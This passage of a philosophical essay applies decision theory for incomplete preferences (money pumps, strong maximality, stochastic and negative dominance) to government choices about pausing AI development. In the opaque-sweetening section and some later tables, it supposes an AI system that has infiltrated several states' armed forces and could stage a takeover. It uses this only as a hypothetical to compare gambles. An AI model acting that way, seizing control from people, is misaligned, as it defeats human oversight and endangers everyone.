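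The premises first lead to a principle of precaution about the pause. Lifting the pause and then reimposing it is irrational, by a version of Premise 3. Premise 4 implies that one of the two steps must be a mistake, unless the government's preferences are irrational. Premise 2 rules out the second step, because the original pause is no longer available and the reimposed one is not worse than Proceed. So if the government reimposes the pause, lifting it was the mistake. Premise 5 then implies that lifting it is a mistake whatever the government does next. The government must therefore keep Delay, even though Proceed is no worse.

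This protects the government from the simple pump. But Gustafsson has a longer one, the Precaution Money Pump, which exploits the government's use of the principle. Suppose a rival state will make four offers in turn to a government under Delay, and the government knows all of them in advance. Accepting an offer ends the sequence.

| Offer | Policy if the government accepts | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
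| First | Delay with a small concession | 1.6 + 0.05w |
| Second | Delay with a larger concession | 1.7 + 0.05w |
| Third | Proceed | 1.0 + 0.10w |
| Fourth | Proceed with a concession | 1.1 + 0.10w |
| None accepted | Delay, unchanged | 1.5 + 0.05w |

The government reasons backward from the end. At the fourth offer, it would choose between Delay and a worse version of Proceed. These are incomparable, so it might choose either. Refusing the third offer might therefore lead to the worse version of Proceed, and could not lead to anything better than Proceed itself. Precaution requires the government to accept the third offer.

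So at the second offer, the government would in effect be choosing between Proceed and Delay with the larger concession. These are also incomparable, so it might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore lead to the larger concession, and could not lead to anything better than the smaller one. Precaution thus requires the government to accept the first offer, which adds 100 million expected deaths, even though it could have kept Delay unchanged by refusing all four offers.

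A government that used a single weight would avoid this. At w = 5 it would wait for the third offer and take Proceed, and at w = 20 it would refuse every offer. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete. He adds that if the incomplete preferences are robust enough, an exploiter could repeat the scheme and extract a very large payment up front.

The reasoning seems valid to me, but *There are no coherence theorems* correctly states that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions. It also concludes that the argument for completeness relies on an assumption that is likely false.

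The principle of precaution is strange because it forbids lifting the pause even if the government is certain that it will never reimpose it. Gustafsson discusses a person who knows that they will always break such deadlocks in the same way, and who therefore seems to need no precaution. He replies that nothing in the derivation concerns how certain the person is. He says the derivation could be blocked by the claim that having a tie-breaking rule makes it irrational to depart from that rule later, but this claim contradicts decision-tree separability, which he defends separately. Most of the disagreement therefore concerns Premise 2.

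Gustafsson allows us to distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to care about the difference. Without this limit, people could redescribe outcomes so that no sequence of choices ever counted as irrational. They could escape the argument without denying Premise 2, for example, by treating a pause that the government could have had more cheaply as a different and worse outcome than the same pause when no cheaper one was available. A state that reverses its policy may lose credibility with its allies, but the expected loss should include that harm from the start.

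### Choosing whole plans and keeping to them

The natural reply to the pause case is that the government should compare complete plans instead of single steps. It has three plans, one for each row of the first table, and lifting the pause and then reimposing it is worse than keeping Delay. Seamus Bradley describes a similar choice, in which someone cannot rank a scuba holiday against a safari, even if one of them comes with some extra money. If all four options are available at once, each holiday with and without the money, only the two with the money are permissible.

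But comparing plans at the start is not enough. Suppose the government adopts the plan to lift the pause and continue, lifts the pause, and then compares its plans again. It can no longer keep Delay. It can only continue or reimpose the pause, and neither is better than the other. If the government disregards its earlier plan each time it chooses, it may still end up with the reimposed pause.

The government could instead be resolute, which means choosing a plan at the start and carrying it out. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach, and Gustafsson argues against it as a general way to escape money pumps. A common worry is that a resolute person must sometimes act against their preferences when the time comes. This makes resoluteness much harder to defend when preferences are circular than when they are incomplete. The academic with circular preferences would have to turn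 down a contract they preferred. But when the government reaches the second fork, continuing with Proceed is no worse than reimposing the pause, so keeping to the plan goes against none of its preferences.

A government might also do without a plan and let its past choices limit its later ones, refusing any policy worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up Delay, for example, it would not accept a costlier version of Delay.

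Gustafsson objects to this way of thinking because an option one has passed up is a sunk cost. Once Delay is gone, it is hard to see why it should matter. The objection is a good one when someone chooses a worse option because of what they have already spent. Here, though, the government uses its past choices only to select between options that its values leave open. If it may select between them by tossing a coin, it is unclear why it may not do so by consulting its past choices.

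The simple version of the rule does go wrong when the government learns something. Suppose that lifting the pause would quickly show how dangerous development is. There is an even chance of learning that Proceed carries a 5% risk of losing the future, and an even chance of learning that it carries a 15% risk, which average to the original 10%. Consider the plan to lift the pause, continue after good news and reimpose it after bad news:

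½(1.0 + 0.05w) + ½(1.6 + 0.05w) = 1.3 + 0.05w

This plan is better than keeping Delay at every weight, unless finding out involves irreversible steps. But a government that never accepted anything worse than what it had passed up could not carry out the plan, because after bad news it would have to adopt a worse pause than the one it gave up. A satisfactory rule must therefore compare plans that specify what to do in each contingency.

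### Strong maximality and its dynamic version

The most developed rule of this kind builds on work by the philosopher Richard Bradley (not Seamus Bradley). In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), he argues that maximality is slightly too permissive when preferences are incomplete and not transitive.

His example is a teacher who gives three students ranges of marks instead of exact ones. The teacher treats two students as level in a subject if their ranges overlap.

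| Student | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

Ann is clearly better than Bob at mathematics and equal to him in English, so the teacher ranks her above him. Bob and Carol are each better in one subject, so the teacher ranks them equally. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require Ann to rank above Carol, but Bradley thinks the teacher may reasonably decline to draw that conclusion.

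Suppose the teacher must give one of them a prize. Maximality permits Ann or Carol, since nobody ranks above either. But it excludes Bob, who is supposed to be Carol's equal. Strong maximality removes this inconsistency in steps. It first eliminates every option that is worse than another available option. It then eliminates any option equal to one already eliminated, and repeats this until no more can be eliminated. Bob is eliminated first because Ann is better, then Carol because she is equal to Bob, which leaves only Ann.

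Bradley replaces transitivity with a weaker condition that the economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced. A ranking is Suzumura consistent if it contains no circle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. Bradley proves that, for finite sets of options, strong maximality always permits at least one option if and only if the ranking meets this condition. He also proves that strong maximality and ordinary maximality permit exactly the same options when the ranking is transitive.

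The ranking of AI policies is transitive because it comes from unanimity among valuations. Strong maximality therefore permits the same policies as maximality (Proceed, Delay and Short delay) and does not by itself prevent the government from lifting the pause and then reimposing it.

Sami Petersen's extension of the rule, dynamic strong maximality, deals with the sequence. At each fork, the government does two things:

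1. It applies strong maximality to the plans that it can still carry out.
2. Among the plans that survive, it rejects any that the rule had excluded earlier, if another survivor had been permissible at that time.

At the first fork, Step 1 excludes the plan to lift the pause and then reimpose it, because keeping Delay is better. Keeping Delay and lifting the pause for good are both permissible. If the government lifts the pause, then at the second fork Step 1 permits both leaving it lifted and reimposing it. But Step 2 requires the government to leave it lifted, because at the first fork Step 1 excluded the plan to reimpose it but not the plan to leave it lifted.

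In the Precaution Money Pump, the only maximal results are Proceed and unchanged Delay. The government refuses the first two offers, then either accepts Proceed at the third or refuses that too. In the example with new evidence, keeping Delay is not permissible from the start. After bad news, the government may reimpose the pause because doing so is part of a permissible plan.

Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule are never forced into a sure loss, never drift into one, and never pass up a sure gain. In the simplest setting, the agent knows the whole decision tree and reconsiders its plans at every fork. A plan is permissible at a later fork if and only if it was permissible at the start, so the agent can reach all the maximal results and no others. The same holds with chance events, provided the agent's preferences stay the same and the probability of an event does not depend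 on what the agent plans to do after it.

The last condition could easily fail in AI policy. How other states react when a government lifts its pause may depend on whether they expect the pause to return. Petersen also proves a second result for agents who reason backward from the end of the tree, and this result does not need the condition. When such an agent could permissibly choose either of two options at a fork, it works out the rest of the problem once for each option and compares the results. Strong maximality without Step 2 does not guarantee success for these agents.

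These results show that incomplete preferences need not lead to a loss, but they do not refute Gustafsson. Step 2 violates decision-tree separability because it makes a choice depend on plans that are no longer available. A government that inherited Proceed and had never been able to keep the original pause could adopt the costlier pause, but one that had given up the original pause could not, even though both would face the same options with the same consequences.

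I think this violation is acceptable. Separability is persuasive when preferences are complete, because the person can then choose well by considering only the remaining options. If the remaining options are incomparable, their values do not settle the choice, and there is no obvious reason why the person's history should not help settle it. Someone who finds separability obvious even in these cases will take Petersen's rule as further evidence that incomplete preferences are a problem.

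### Two bets and a sure gain

Adam Elga has used choices in sequence to argue that rational people must have precise probabilities. Pettigrew (2025), in *Lecture 4*, gives a similar case. One bookmaker offers you, for £1, a bet that pays £3 if the tennis player Paolini wins her upcoming match. Another then offers you, also for £1, a bet that pays £3 if she loses. If you buy both, you gain £1 whatever happens.

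Suppose your evidence supports any probability of a win from 10% to 90%. The expected value of each bet then ranges from a loss of 70p to a gain of £1.70. Considered separately, each bet is incomparable with refusing it, so maximality and E-admissibility allow you to refuse both. Yet anyone who knows that both offers are coming should not refuse both, since that means giving up a certain £1. Someone with a precise probability never refuses both, because whatever the probability is, at least one of the bets is worth buying.

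Governments can make the same mistake with an imprecise exchange rate. Suppose one bill would tighten controls on AI development. It would add 0.5 billion expected deaths by slowing medical progress, and cut the chance of losing the future by five percentage points. A second bill would fund medical AI, preventing 0.6 billion expected deaths but raising that chance by five percentage points. The first is an improvement only if w is above 10, and the second only if w is below 12. If their effects simply add up, passing both would prevent 100 million expected deaths without changing the chance of losing the future. A legislature that considered the bills one at a time could permissibly reject both.

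The status-quo rule would have prevented the government from lifting and reimposing its pause, but it does badly here. It requires the legislature to reject both bills, since neither is better than the default at every weight. The worst-case rule has the same problem if the bettor treats each tennis bet as the only offer. It requires the bettor to refuse both, because either bet might have an expected loss and refusing has none.

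Dynamic strong maximality again provides a reply. The plan to refuse both bets is worse than the plan to buy both, so the rule excludes it at the start. If you refuse the first bet, you must then buy the second. This reply has a familiar drawback. Suppose two people with the same evidence face the same second bet, but one turned down the first bet and the other never heard of it. The first person must buy the second bet while the other may refuse it, which will seem arbitrary to anyone who accepts separability. But the rule only requires the first person to do something they already considered permissible.

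The reply works only if the chooser knows about both offers in advance. A legislature that rejected the first bill without knowing the second was coming was unlucky rather than irrational, and a government with a precise weight can be unlucky too.

### Acting as if the ranking were complete

A more troubling objection is that these replies save incomplete preferences by removing their effect on choices. Once a government following Petersen's rule has lifted the pause, it will refuse every costlier version of Delay, just as a government with w = 5 would. Its incomplete preferences seem only to have made it hesitate before it began to act like a government with complete ones.

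Petersen's answer relies on Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices that preferences permit, the choices they require and the choice a person actually makes. If we see a government continue with Proceed, we learn only which choice it made. Its preferences also permitted it to keep Delay at the start, and they would still have done so if Proceed had been slightly better, which cannot happen under a complete ranking.

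He accepts that some completion can occur when options appear that nobody had considered. Suppose a government lifts the pause, believing it can never be reimposed, then discovers that it can be, at a higher cost. If the rule takes account of the original pause, the government must continue with Proceed, even though it never had the chance to compare Proceed with the costlier pause and would find them incomparable.

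Petersen proves that this process has a limit. It leads to no completion if the new choices lead only to outcomes that were already available. If they lead to new outcomes, we can sort all the outcomes into groups whose members are comparable only with each other, and the choice between the best members of different groups stays open.

The second result assumes that if one option is comparable with a second, and the second with a third, then the first is comparable with the third. The AI policies violate this assumption. Arms race is worse than both Proceed and Delay, so it is comparable with each, but Proceed and Delay are incomparable. The guarantee therefore does not cover the example, although a weaker guarantee might.

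In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) make a related point without relying on sequences. They consider a person who does not yet know which decision they will face and must decide in advance what to pick in each case. They call these instructions a picking strategy and judge it by the results of the options it would pick. They then ask which strategies each decision rule would permit.

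The idea is easy to apply to AI policy. Suppose that there is an even chance that the government will have to choose between Proceed and Delay, and an even chance that it will have to choose between Proceed and the costlier pause. Maximality permits every option in both cases. Here are three strategies:

| Strategy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Proceed in the first case, costlier pause in the second | 1.3 + 0.075w |
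| Toss a fair coin in either case | 1.275 + 0.075w |
| Delay in the first case, Proceed in the second | 1.25 + 0.075w |

The third strategy is better than the other two at every weight. The first uses a weight below 10 in one case and above 12 in the other. It leads to 50 million more expected deaths than the third, and the coin toss leads to 25 million more than the third. The government will make only one of these choices, so nobody has money-pumped it, but because it fails to coordinate its choices, it still does worse than it could.

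Pettigrew and colleagues prove general results of this kind for sets of probabilities. E-admissibility rejects any picking strategy that does not almost surely maximize expected utility under a single probability function. Maximality does the same if the person has precise probabilities for the decisions they might face, spread over a broad enough range. Both rules often forbid picking at random from the options they allow. The worst-case rule performs worst of the three, because under some kinds of uncertainty about the coming decision it rejects the choices it recommends.

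E-admissibility and maximality do not undermine themselves in that way, because a person can satisfy both by choosing one probability function from the set and using it for every choice. But Pettigrew and colleagues then ask how this differs from saying that everyone should maximize expected utility and that several probability functions are reasonable.

I think a government with many decisions ahead of it would behave almost the same either way. A finance ministry that applied w = 5 to medical research and w = 20 to computing controls would waste lives by its own standards, even if both weights were acceptable. The remaining difference is that a government that chose w = 5 only to keep its decisions consistent need not think a government that used 20 is mistaken.

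The result assumes that the government can assign definite probabilities to the decisions it will face, which is optimistic for AI. If the government faces only one decision, or cannot say what else might come up, it has less to coordinate and less reason to settle on a single weight.

### Governments that cannot bind their successors

All of these remedies assume an agent who remembers its past choices, keeps the same preferences and can rely on itself to carry out a plan. A state whose leaders change every few years does none of these things reliably.

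Suppose one government uses w = 5 and the next uses w = 20. The first lifts the pause because its expected loss falls from 1.75 to 1.5. The second reimposes it because its expected loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6. Each government has a complete ranking and improves matters by its own standards, but both would have preferred the original pause to the combined result. When leaders disagree, giving each of them complete preferences does not prevent this loss. Gustafsson's argument is about what rationality requires of one person, so it gives a state no reason to think that a precise exchange rate for each government would solve its problem.

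How likely the situation is also matters here. Gustafsson can set likelihood aside because he thinks rational preferences should not depend on luck. But few governments will ever face four carefully ordered offers from a rival, while many will take over from a government that made the opposite choice.

What a government can do is treat its successor's decision as an event to predict instead of as a later step in its own plan. Let q be the chance that the next government will reimpose the pause. The expected loss from lifting it is then:

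(1 − q)(1.0 + 0.10w) + q(1.6 + 0.05w)

At w = 5, this is smaller than the loss from keeping Delay only if q is below about 71%. If q is above five-sixths, lifting the pause is worse than keeping it for every w from 0 to 50. Under maximality, the government then may not lift it. This conclusion doesn't require a precise weight, a resolute government or any principle about past choices. The government might have to keep a policy that it would replace if it expected the replacement to last.

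Dynamic strong maximality is harder to apply across governments. It would require a new government to continue with Proceed because its predecessor gave up a cheaper pause. A person who follows the rule is limited by their own earlier choice, but the new government may have opposed that choice, and voters may have elected it for that reason. Decision-tree separability seemed too strong for an individual with incomplete preferences, but it comes close to describing how such a government would see its position. The cheaper pause is gone, and if w = 20 is an acceptable weight, reimposing the pause is reasonable given the remaining options.

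The state therefore has to prevent the loss before the first government acts. A legislature could require the main opposition party's support to impose or lift a pause, which would make a reversal less likely. It could also ask the parties to agree in advance on what evidence would justify a reversal, so that a later government could still respond to bad news without reopening the question of how to weigh deaths against the future. Both measures would make the existing policy harder to change, and the parties would have to accept this before they knew which of them it would favor.

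## Gambles between incomparable outcomes

Every policy on advanced AI is a gamble with many possible outcomes. The comparisons so far have averaged over those outcomes, using one valuation at a time. This method can favor one policy even when the government is certain that neither will turn out better than the other. Some philosophers think this discredits the method, while others think the method gets such cases right.

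### Opaque sweetening

*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) presents a puzzle, known as opaque sweetening, about someone who has no preference between two items and would still have none if either came with a small bonus. A coin toss determines which item goes into which of two opaque boxes, and the person then sees a dollar added to the right-hand box. Taking that box seems the obvious choice. But if the person could look inside, they would find one item on the left and the other plus a dollar on the right, and they would have no preference between them.

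The same thing can happen with catastrophes. Suppose an AI system has infiltrated the armed forces of several states, and a government has two possible responses. One will end in a recoverable war and the other in a takeover. Which leads to which depends on a fact about the system that the government can't discover in time. The two possibilities are equally likely, so we can call them heads and tails. The second response includes an evacuation that would save ten million lives whichever disaster follows.

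| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First response | War with 2 billion deaths | Takeover with 10 million deaths |
| Second response | Takeover with no deaths | War with 1.99 billion deaths |

If w can be anything from 0 to 50, the two outcomes are incomparable on heads and also on tails. On heads, the second response has the smaller loss only if w is below 2. On tails, it has the smaller loss only if w is above 1.98. The expected losses are:

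First response: ½(2) + ½(0.01 + w) = 1.005 + 0.5w

Second response: ½(w) + ½(1.99) = 0.995 + 0.5w

The second response is better at every weight, with ten million fewer expected deaths. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, shows that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. Both options have the same chance of each unimproved outcome, so however those outcomes are valued, their values cancel and the options differ only by the improvement.

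Maximality and E-admissibility therefore exclude the first response, and the worst-case rule and minimax regret also favor the second. Of the rules discussed so far, only interval dominance permits the first. Hare leans toward prospectism, which is essentially E-admissibility applied to the coherent ways of completing a person's preferences.

### The case for following prospects

An option's prospect is the list of its possible outcomes with their probabilities. Hare gives two arguments for choosing by prospects. The first argument is that the ten million lives are a reason to choose the second response, and there is no reason to choose the first. Each response has a 50% chance of ending in war and a 50% chance of ending in takeover, so wanting to avoid one of these disasters is no reason to prefer either response.

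The second argument introduces a third response, which swaps the second response's outcomes, so that heads leads to the war with 1.99 billion deaths and tails leads to the bloodless takeover. The third response is better than the first however the coin lands. But the second and third responses give the same outcomes the same probabilities, and it is hard to see why the government should care which outcome goes with heads. If these two responses are equally good, the second is also better than the first.

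Bales, Cohen and Handfield reject both arguments in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Against the first, they imagine a charity offering a choice of two boxes to someone whose house has burned down. One box contains a voucher for a suit shop, the other contains a voucher for a casual clothes shop, and the right-hand box also contains a dollar. If a coin landed heads, the charity put the casual voucher in the left-hand box and added a suit to both boxes. If it landed tails, the charity put the casual voucher in the right-hand box and added no suit. The person wants a suit and casual clothes together far more than any other combination, and only the left-hand box can provide both, so they should take it. Yet the two boxes have the same chance of containing each voucher and of containing a suit, and the right-hand box has an extra dollar.

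This is a good objection to counting reasons one component at a time, since the value of a suit depends on what comes with it. But deaths and lost potential simply add up in the catastrophe example, so the objection doesn't apply there. It also doesn't affect the argument from the third response, which compares whole outcomes.

Against that argument, Bales and colleagues suggest that we are really responding to the fact that the third response is better in both cases. If so, changing the odds should make no difference. But if heads has a probability of five-sixths, the third response is still better than the first however the coin lands, while the second is no longer better than the first at every weight. They find it surprising that the case for the second response depends on even odds.

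With these odds, the first response will probably lead to a war and the second to a takeover, so the government again has to ask which disaster is worse. The first response now has the smaller expected loss at weights above about 2. Even odds matter because they make both disasters equally likely under either response.

### The case for following states

A state is one way the world might be, such as the coin landing heads. Bales and colleagues defend Competitiveness, the principle that an action is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than the outcome of any alternative. They apply it only where the choice doesn't affect how likely each state is. Competitiveness permits the first response, which leads to a war instead of a takeover on heads and a takeover instead of a war on tails, because neither outcome is worse than the other.

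Schoenfield reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that we care about expected value only because we care about actual value. If neither spinach nor kale would make you healthier than the other, a doctor who insists on spinach is no longer just looking after your health. Likewise, the government knows that the second response won't produce a better outcome than the first. On Schoenfield's view, a theory that still requires the second response has "an expected-value fetish".

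Hare also considers an argument from deference. If the government knew how the coin had landed, it would have no preference between the two responses. It already knows that it would have no preference, so it can surely adopt the attitude of its better-informed self.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025) reply in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that such deference is not always reasonable. Suppose two responses both lead to war, but one saves ten million lives if the coin lands heads and the other saves them if it lands tails. The government should now be indifferent between these responses, even though it knows that its better-informed self would not be. Rabinowicz has made the same point. A defender of deference therefore has to explain why we should copy our better-informed selves' lack of preference but not their lack of indifference.

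They reply to arguments like Schoenfield's by saying that final outcomes matter because of their specific features, such as how many people die and whether humanity keeps its future. Both responses have the same chance of losing the future, and the second has fewer expected deaths. A government that ignores this because neither outcome is better overall focuses on the overall ranking instead of the considerations that produce it.

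How persuasive the spinach analogy is depends on why the disasters are incomparable. If a correct weight exists but nobody knows it, the government isn't certain that neither outcome will be better, so Schoenfield's principle doesn't apply. If the weight is vague, the choice affects how good the outcome is on each sharpening. At w = 5, for example, the second response is worse by 3 on heads and better by 3.02 on tails, so it is an ordinary gamble with slightly favorable terms. Schoenfield finds it odd that a choice could be definitely obligatory when it is indefinite which outcome is better, but we should expect this if the same gamble is the right choice on every sharpening, for different reasons. The analogy works best for strict incomparability and for parity, the view Schoenfield assumes.

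Comparing gambles state by state also has strange consequences. Bales and colleagues find a stronger version of their principle attractive, on which we must choose a competitive action if some of the alternatives are not competitive. This would explain why a war that is certain to kill 1.99 billion people seems preferable to a gamble that leads to a war with 2 billion deaths on heads and a takeover on tails. But Francis and Gustafsson show that the stronger principle can produce preferences that run in a circle. Suppose there are three policies and three equally likely states. In the first state, policy A leads to the smaller war, B to the larger war and C to a takeover. In the second, A leads to a takeover, B to the smaller war and C to the larger. In the third, A leads to the larger war, B to a takeover and C to the smaller war. A has the better outcome than B in the first state, and in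 each of the other two states one of them leads to a war and the other to a takeover, so the stronger principle favors A over B. For the same reason, it favors B over C and C over A.

Competitiveness avoids the circle because it never requires anything. But Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, shows that it can conflict with the usual way of evaluating gambles that involve only one kind of loss. Suppose one policy has an even chance of saving or losing a billion lives, and another has an even chance of gaining 20% of humanity's potential or losing 10%. If we value each good in proportion to its amount and are neutral about risk, the first policy is exactly as good as doing nothing and the second is better than doing nothing, so the second is better than the first. Yet if both policies do well in the same state and badly in the other, their outcomes are incomparable in each state, so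 Competitiveness permits choosing the first.

Anyone who compares options state by state also needs a theory to replace the rules that use expected scores. Hare developed one, deferentialism, but ultimately rejected it. Roughly, it lets a person use different valuations in different states. With w = 50 on heads and w = 0 on tails, the first response has an expected loss of 1.005 and the second 25.995. But the value of the future does not depend on how the coin lands. Interval dominance mixed weights in a similar way. Lederman points out that deferentialism even permits a risk-neutral person to refuse a coin toss that wins them a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses them one on tails.

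### Stochastic dominance with an incomplete ranking

The argument from the third response relies on stochastic dominance, which says roughly that a gamble is better if it gives better chances of good outcomes. On the usual definition, one gamble dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to produce something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to do so.

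This definition fails when outcomes are incomparable, as Jeffrey Russell noticed and Lederman (2023) explains in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Suppose one policy has a 67% chance of avoiding disaster and a 33% chance of extinction. Another has a one-third chance each of no disaster, the war and the bloodless takeover. The first policy has a 67% chance of an outcome at least as good as the war. The second has only a 66.7% chance, because the takeover is not at least as good as the war. The chances are the same for an outcome at least as good as the takeover. The first policy also has a better chance of avoiding disaster, and both policies are certain to do at least as well as extinction. Under the usual definition, the first policy therefore dominates, although it is the only one that could cause extinction and has the larger expected loss at every weight from 0 to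 50.

Russell's repair divides both gambles into slices of equal probability. One gamble dominates the other if we can pair its slices with the other's so that its outcome is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. The policy that risks extinction fails this test because extinction is not at least as good as any outcome of the other policy. The second response to the AI system passes because we can pair its war with the first response's war and its takeover with the first response's takeover.

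Francis and Gustafsson argue that stochastic dominance should guide choices like this one, using three assumptions:

1. *Transitivity.* The ranking of gambles is transitive.
2. *The sure-thing principle.* If two gambles have the same outcome in some states, we can ignore those states when comparing them.
3. *Coin-flip indifference for comparable outcomes.* If one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect that matters, it is a matter of indifference which of them goes with heads and which with tails.

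The third assumption doesn't mention incomparable outcomes, so critics of stochastic dominance have much less reason to reject it. But the three assumptions together extend this indifference to incomparable outcomes. The proof needs an outcome that is worse in every respect than both the war and the takeover, and extinction will do. Consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
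|---|---|---|---|
| First | War | Takeover | Extinction |
| Second | Extinction | Takeover | War |
| Third | Takeover | Extinction | War |
| Fourth | Takeover | War | Extinction |

The first two gambles differ only in that the war and extinction are swapped between States 1 and 3. These outcomes are comparable, so by Assumptions 2 and 3 the gambles are equally good. The same reasoning applies to the second and third gambles, which differ only by a swap of extinction and the takeover, and to the third and fourth, which differ only by a swap of extinction and the war. By transitivity, the first gamble is as good as the fourth. Both lead to extinction in State 3, so we can ignore that state. This leaves two even gambles between the war and the takeover, with the outcomes swapped, so it doesn't matter which disaster is assigned to heads.

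We can then swap the outcomes of the first response without making it better or worse. The second response is better than the swapped version whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it is better than the original.

A defender of incompleteness can accept this conclusion and reject Competitiveness. Someone who wants to keep Competitiveness must give up one of the three assumptions. Rejecting the third would mean caring whether heads or tails brings a war, even when the only alternative is extinction, which would make it hard to compare almost any two gambles by their probabilities. Rejecting the sure-thing principle is more defensible, since some theories of risk aversion do so, but risk aversion is no reason to distinguish between two gambles with the same chances of the same outcomes.

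### Negative dominance

A weaker principle than Competitiveness, which Lederman calls negative dominance, creates more problems. It says that one gamble is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The two outcomes need not occur in the same state. The principle therefore allows the second response to be better than the first, because a war with 1.99 billion deaths is better than a war with 2 billion.

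Ranking the coin toss between Proceed and Delay above Short delay violates negative dominance if each policy's figures are certain, so that Proceed, for example, would kill exactly one billion people and destroy exactly 10% of humanity's potential. Neither Proceed nor Delay is better than Short delay, yet the toss between them is better at every weight. If negative dominance is correct, the toss cannot be better overall, and the lottery argument against Short delay fails.

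The principle rarely applies directly to real policies, because most of them could end either well or badly. For example, Proceed might lead to no disaster and Short delay might lead to extinction, so some outcome of Proceed is better than some outcome of Short delay. The conflict still matters, because it casts doubt on averaging scores across incomparable outcomes.

If the ranking is complete, negative dominance is hard to deny, because it then means only that if every outcome of one gamble is at least as good as every outcome of another, the first gamble is at least as good as the second. Lederman proves that negative dominance conflicts with independence when the ranking is incomplete in a natural way. Independence is the principle that mixing two gambles with a third, in the same proportions, does not change which is better. The proof also assumes that a gamble involving only one kind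 of good is exactly as good as its average outcome. Lederman's informal example is about Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks, but the two goods could equally be lives and potential. Everything is measured as a gain or loss from some baseline.

1. An even chance of saving or costing 400 million lives is exactly as good as the baseline. So is an even chance of gaining or losing four percentage points of humanity's potential.
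2. By independence, a coin toss between these two gambles is also as good as the baseline. It has four equally likely outcomes.
3. Now improve two of the outcomes. Add a gain of four points to the outcome that costs 400 million lives, and add 400 million lives saved to the outcome that loses four points. The new gamble is better than the baseline.
4. Two of the four outcomes now gain four points. One of them costs 400 million lives and the other costs none, so a coin toss between them is as good as gaining four points at a cost of 200 million lives.
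5. The other two outcomes save 400 million lives. One of them loses four points and the other loses none, so a coin toss between them is as good as saving 400 million lives at a cost of two points.
6. By independence, a coin toss between the results in Steps 4 and 5 is as good as the gamble in Step 3, so it is better than the baseline.

The result in Step 4 is better than the baseline only if w is above 5, and the result in Step 5 is better only if w is below 20. Both are therefore incomparable with the baseline when w ranges from 0 to 50, but the coin toss between them is better than the baseline. Under negative dominance, this is impossible.

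Lederman also shows that the conflict doesn't require valuing each good in proportion to its amount or being neutral about risk. It can arise whenever each gamble over a single good is as good as some fixed amount of that good between the gamble's best and worst results, and certain outcomes can be balanced so that the gamble between them is equal to the baseline.

A defender of incompleteness can reject negative dominance. Francis and Gustafsson support this with an example. One job package pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation. Another offers an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. Someone might be unable to rank the first package against either outcome of the gamble. But the gamble averages only $150,000 and 30 days, so a person who values both money and vacation in proportion to their amount has good reason to prefer the first package to the gamble.

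A drawback of averaging is that a coin toss can seem to create a preference from nothing. Lederman imagines Mira, who cannot choose between keeping her collection and making either of two trades. If she is instead offered a coin toss between the trades, averaging implies that she should take it. Yet she doesn't enjoy gambling, and she will end up with a trade that she did not prefer to keeping her collection. A government that prefers the coin toss to Short delay is in the same position.

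The other option is to reject independence. Lederman constructs a consistent theory that keeps negative dominance and stochastic dominance, and lets us replace a gamble with its average only if all its possible outcomes are comparable with each other. But on this theory, a coin toss between two gambles may fail to be as good as the baseline even when each gamble is exactly as good as the baseline. The usual reason for rejecting independence is risk aversion, which doesn't seem to explain this failure. We would also have to stop scoring gambles by their expected value on each valuation, since that method always satisfies independence. Lederman has doubts about both options.

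For the choice between catastrophes, rejecting negative dominance seems less damaging than rejecting independence. An official already cares about deaths and lost potential separately, and the coin toss does better than Short delay on both. Rejecting independence would save Short delay from the lottery argument, but it would also mean giving up the calculations that made it possible to compare the policies.

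### A dominance argument against incompleteness

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, first circulated as *Share the Sugar*, turn negative dominance into an argument that outcomes are never incomparable, or at least not in most of the ways philosophers have proposed. Their argument has five premises:

1. *Negative dominance.* A gamble is better than another only if one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's.
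2. *Personal good.* Suppose everyone has the same chance of existing under two gambles. If each person's prospects under the first are at least as good, judged by stochastic dominance, and someone's are better, then the first gamble is better.
3. *Incomparability transmission.* If two outcomes differ only in which of two incomparable lives one person has, the outcomes are incomparable too.
4. *Small improvements.* If an outcome is incomparable with two others, we can make it slightly better or slightly worse for someone while it remains incomparable with both.
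5. *Richness.* The ranking covers all the outcomes and gambles that the argument uses.

In the simplest case, two people might each become an artist or a banker. The argument also works for whole populations if we replace Premise 3 with a similar claim about groups of people. To apply it to catastrophes, we can imagine civilizations like ours on two distant planets, and a single coin toss that decides what happens to both.

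| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | War on Planet A, takeover on Planet B | Takeover on Planet A, war on Planet B |
| Second gamble | War on both planets, with ten million fewer deaths on Planet A | Takeover on both planets |

Under both gambles, each planet has an even chance of a war and an even chance of a takeover. We can suppose that everyone, including people not yet born, is as likely to exist under one gamble as under the other. The only difference in anyone's prospects is that ten million people on Planet A would survive the war under the second gamble but not under the first. By Premise 2, the second gamble is better.

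But no outcome of the second gamble is better than any outcome of the first. For example, a takeover on both planets differs from a takeover on one and a war on the other only in what happens on one planet, so these outcomes are incomparable by the group version of Premise 3. The slightly smaller death toll on Planet A doesn't change the other comparisons. So by Premise 1, the second gamble is not better than the first, which contradicts Premise 2.

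The valuations agree with Premise 2. The first gamble loses 2 + w whether the coin lands heads or tails. The second loses 3.99 on heads and 2w on tails, an average of 1.995 + w. The second is therefore better by five million expected deaths at every weight.

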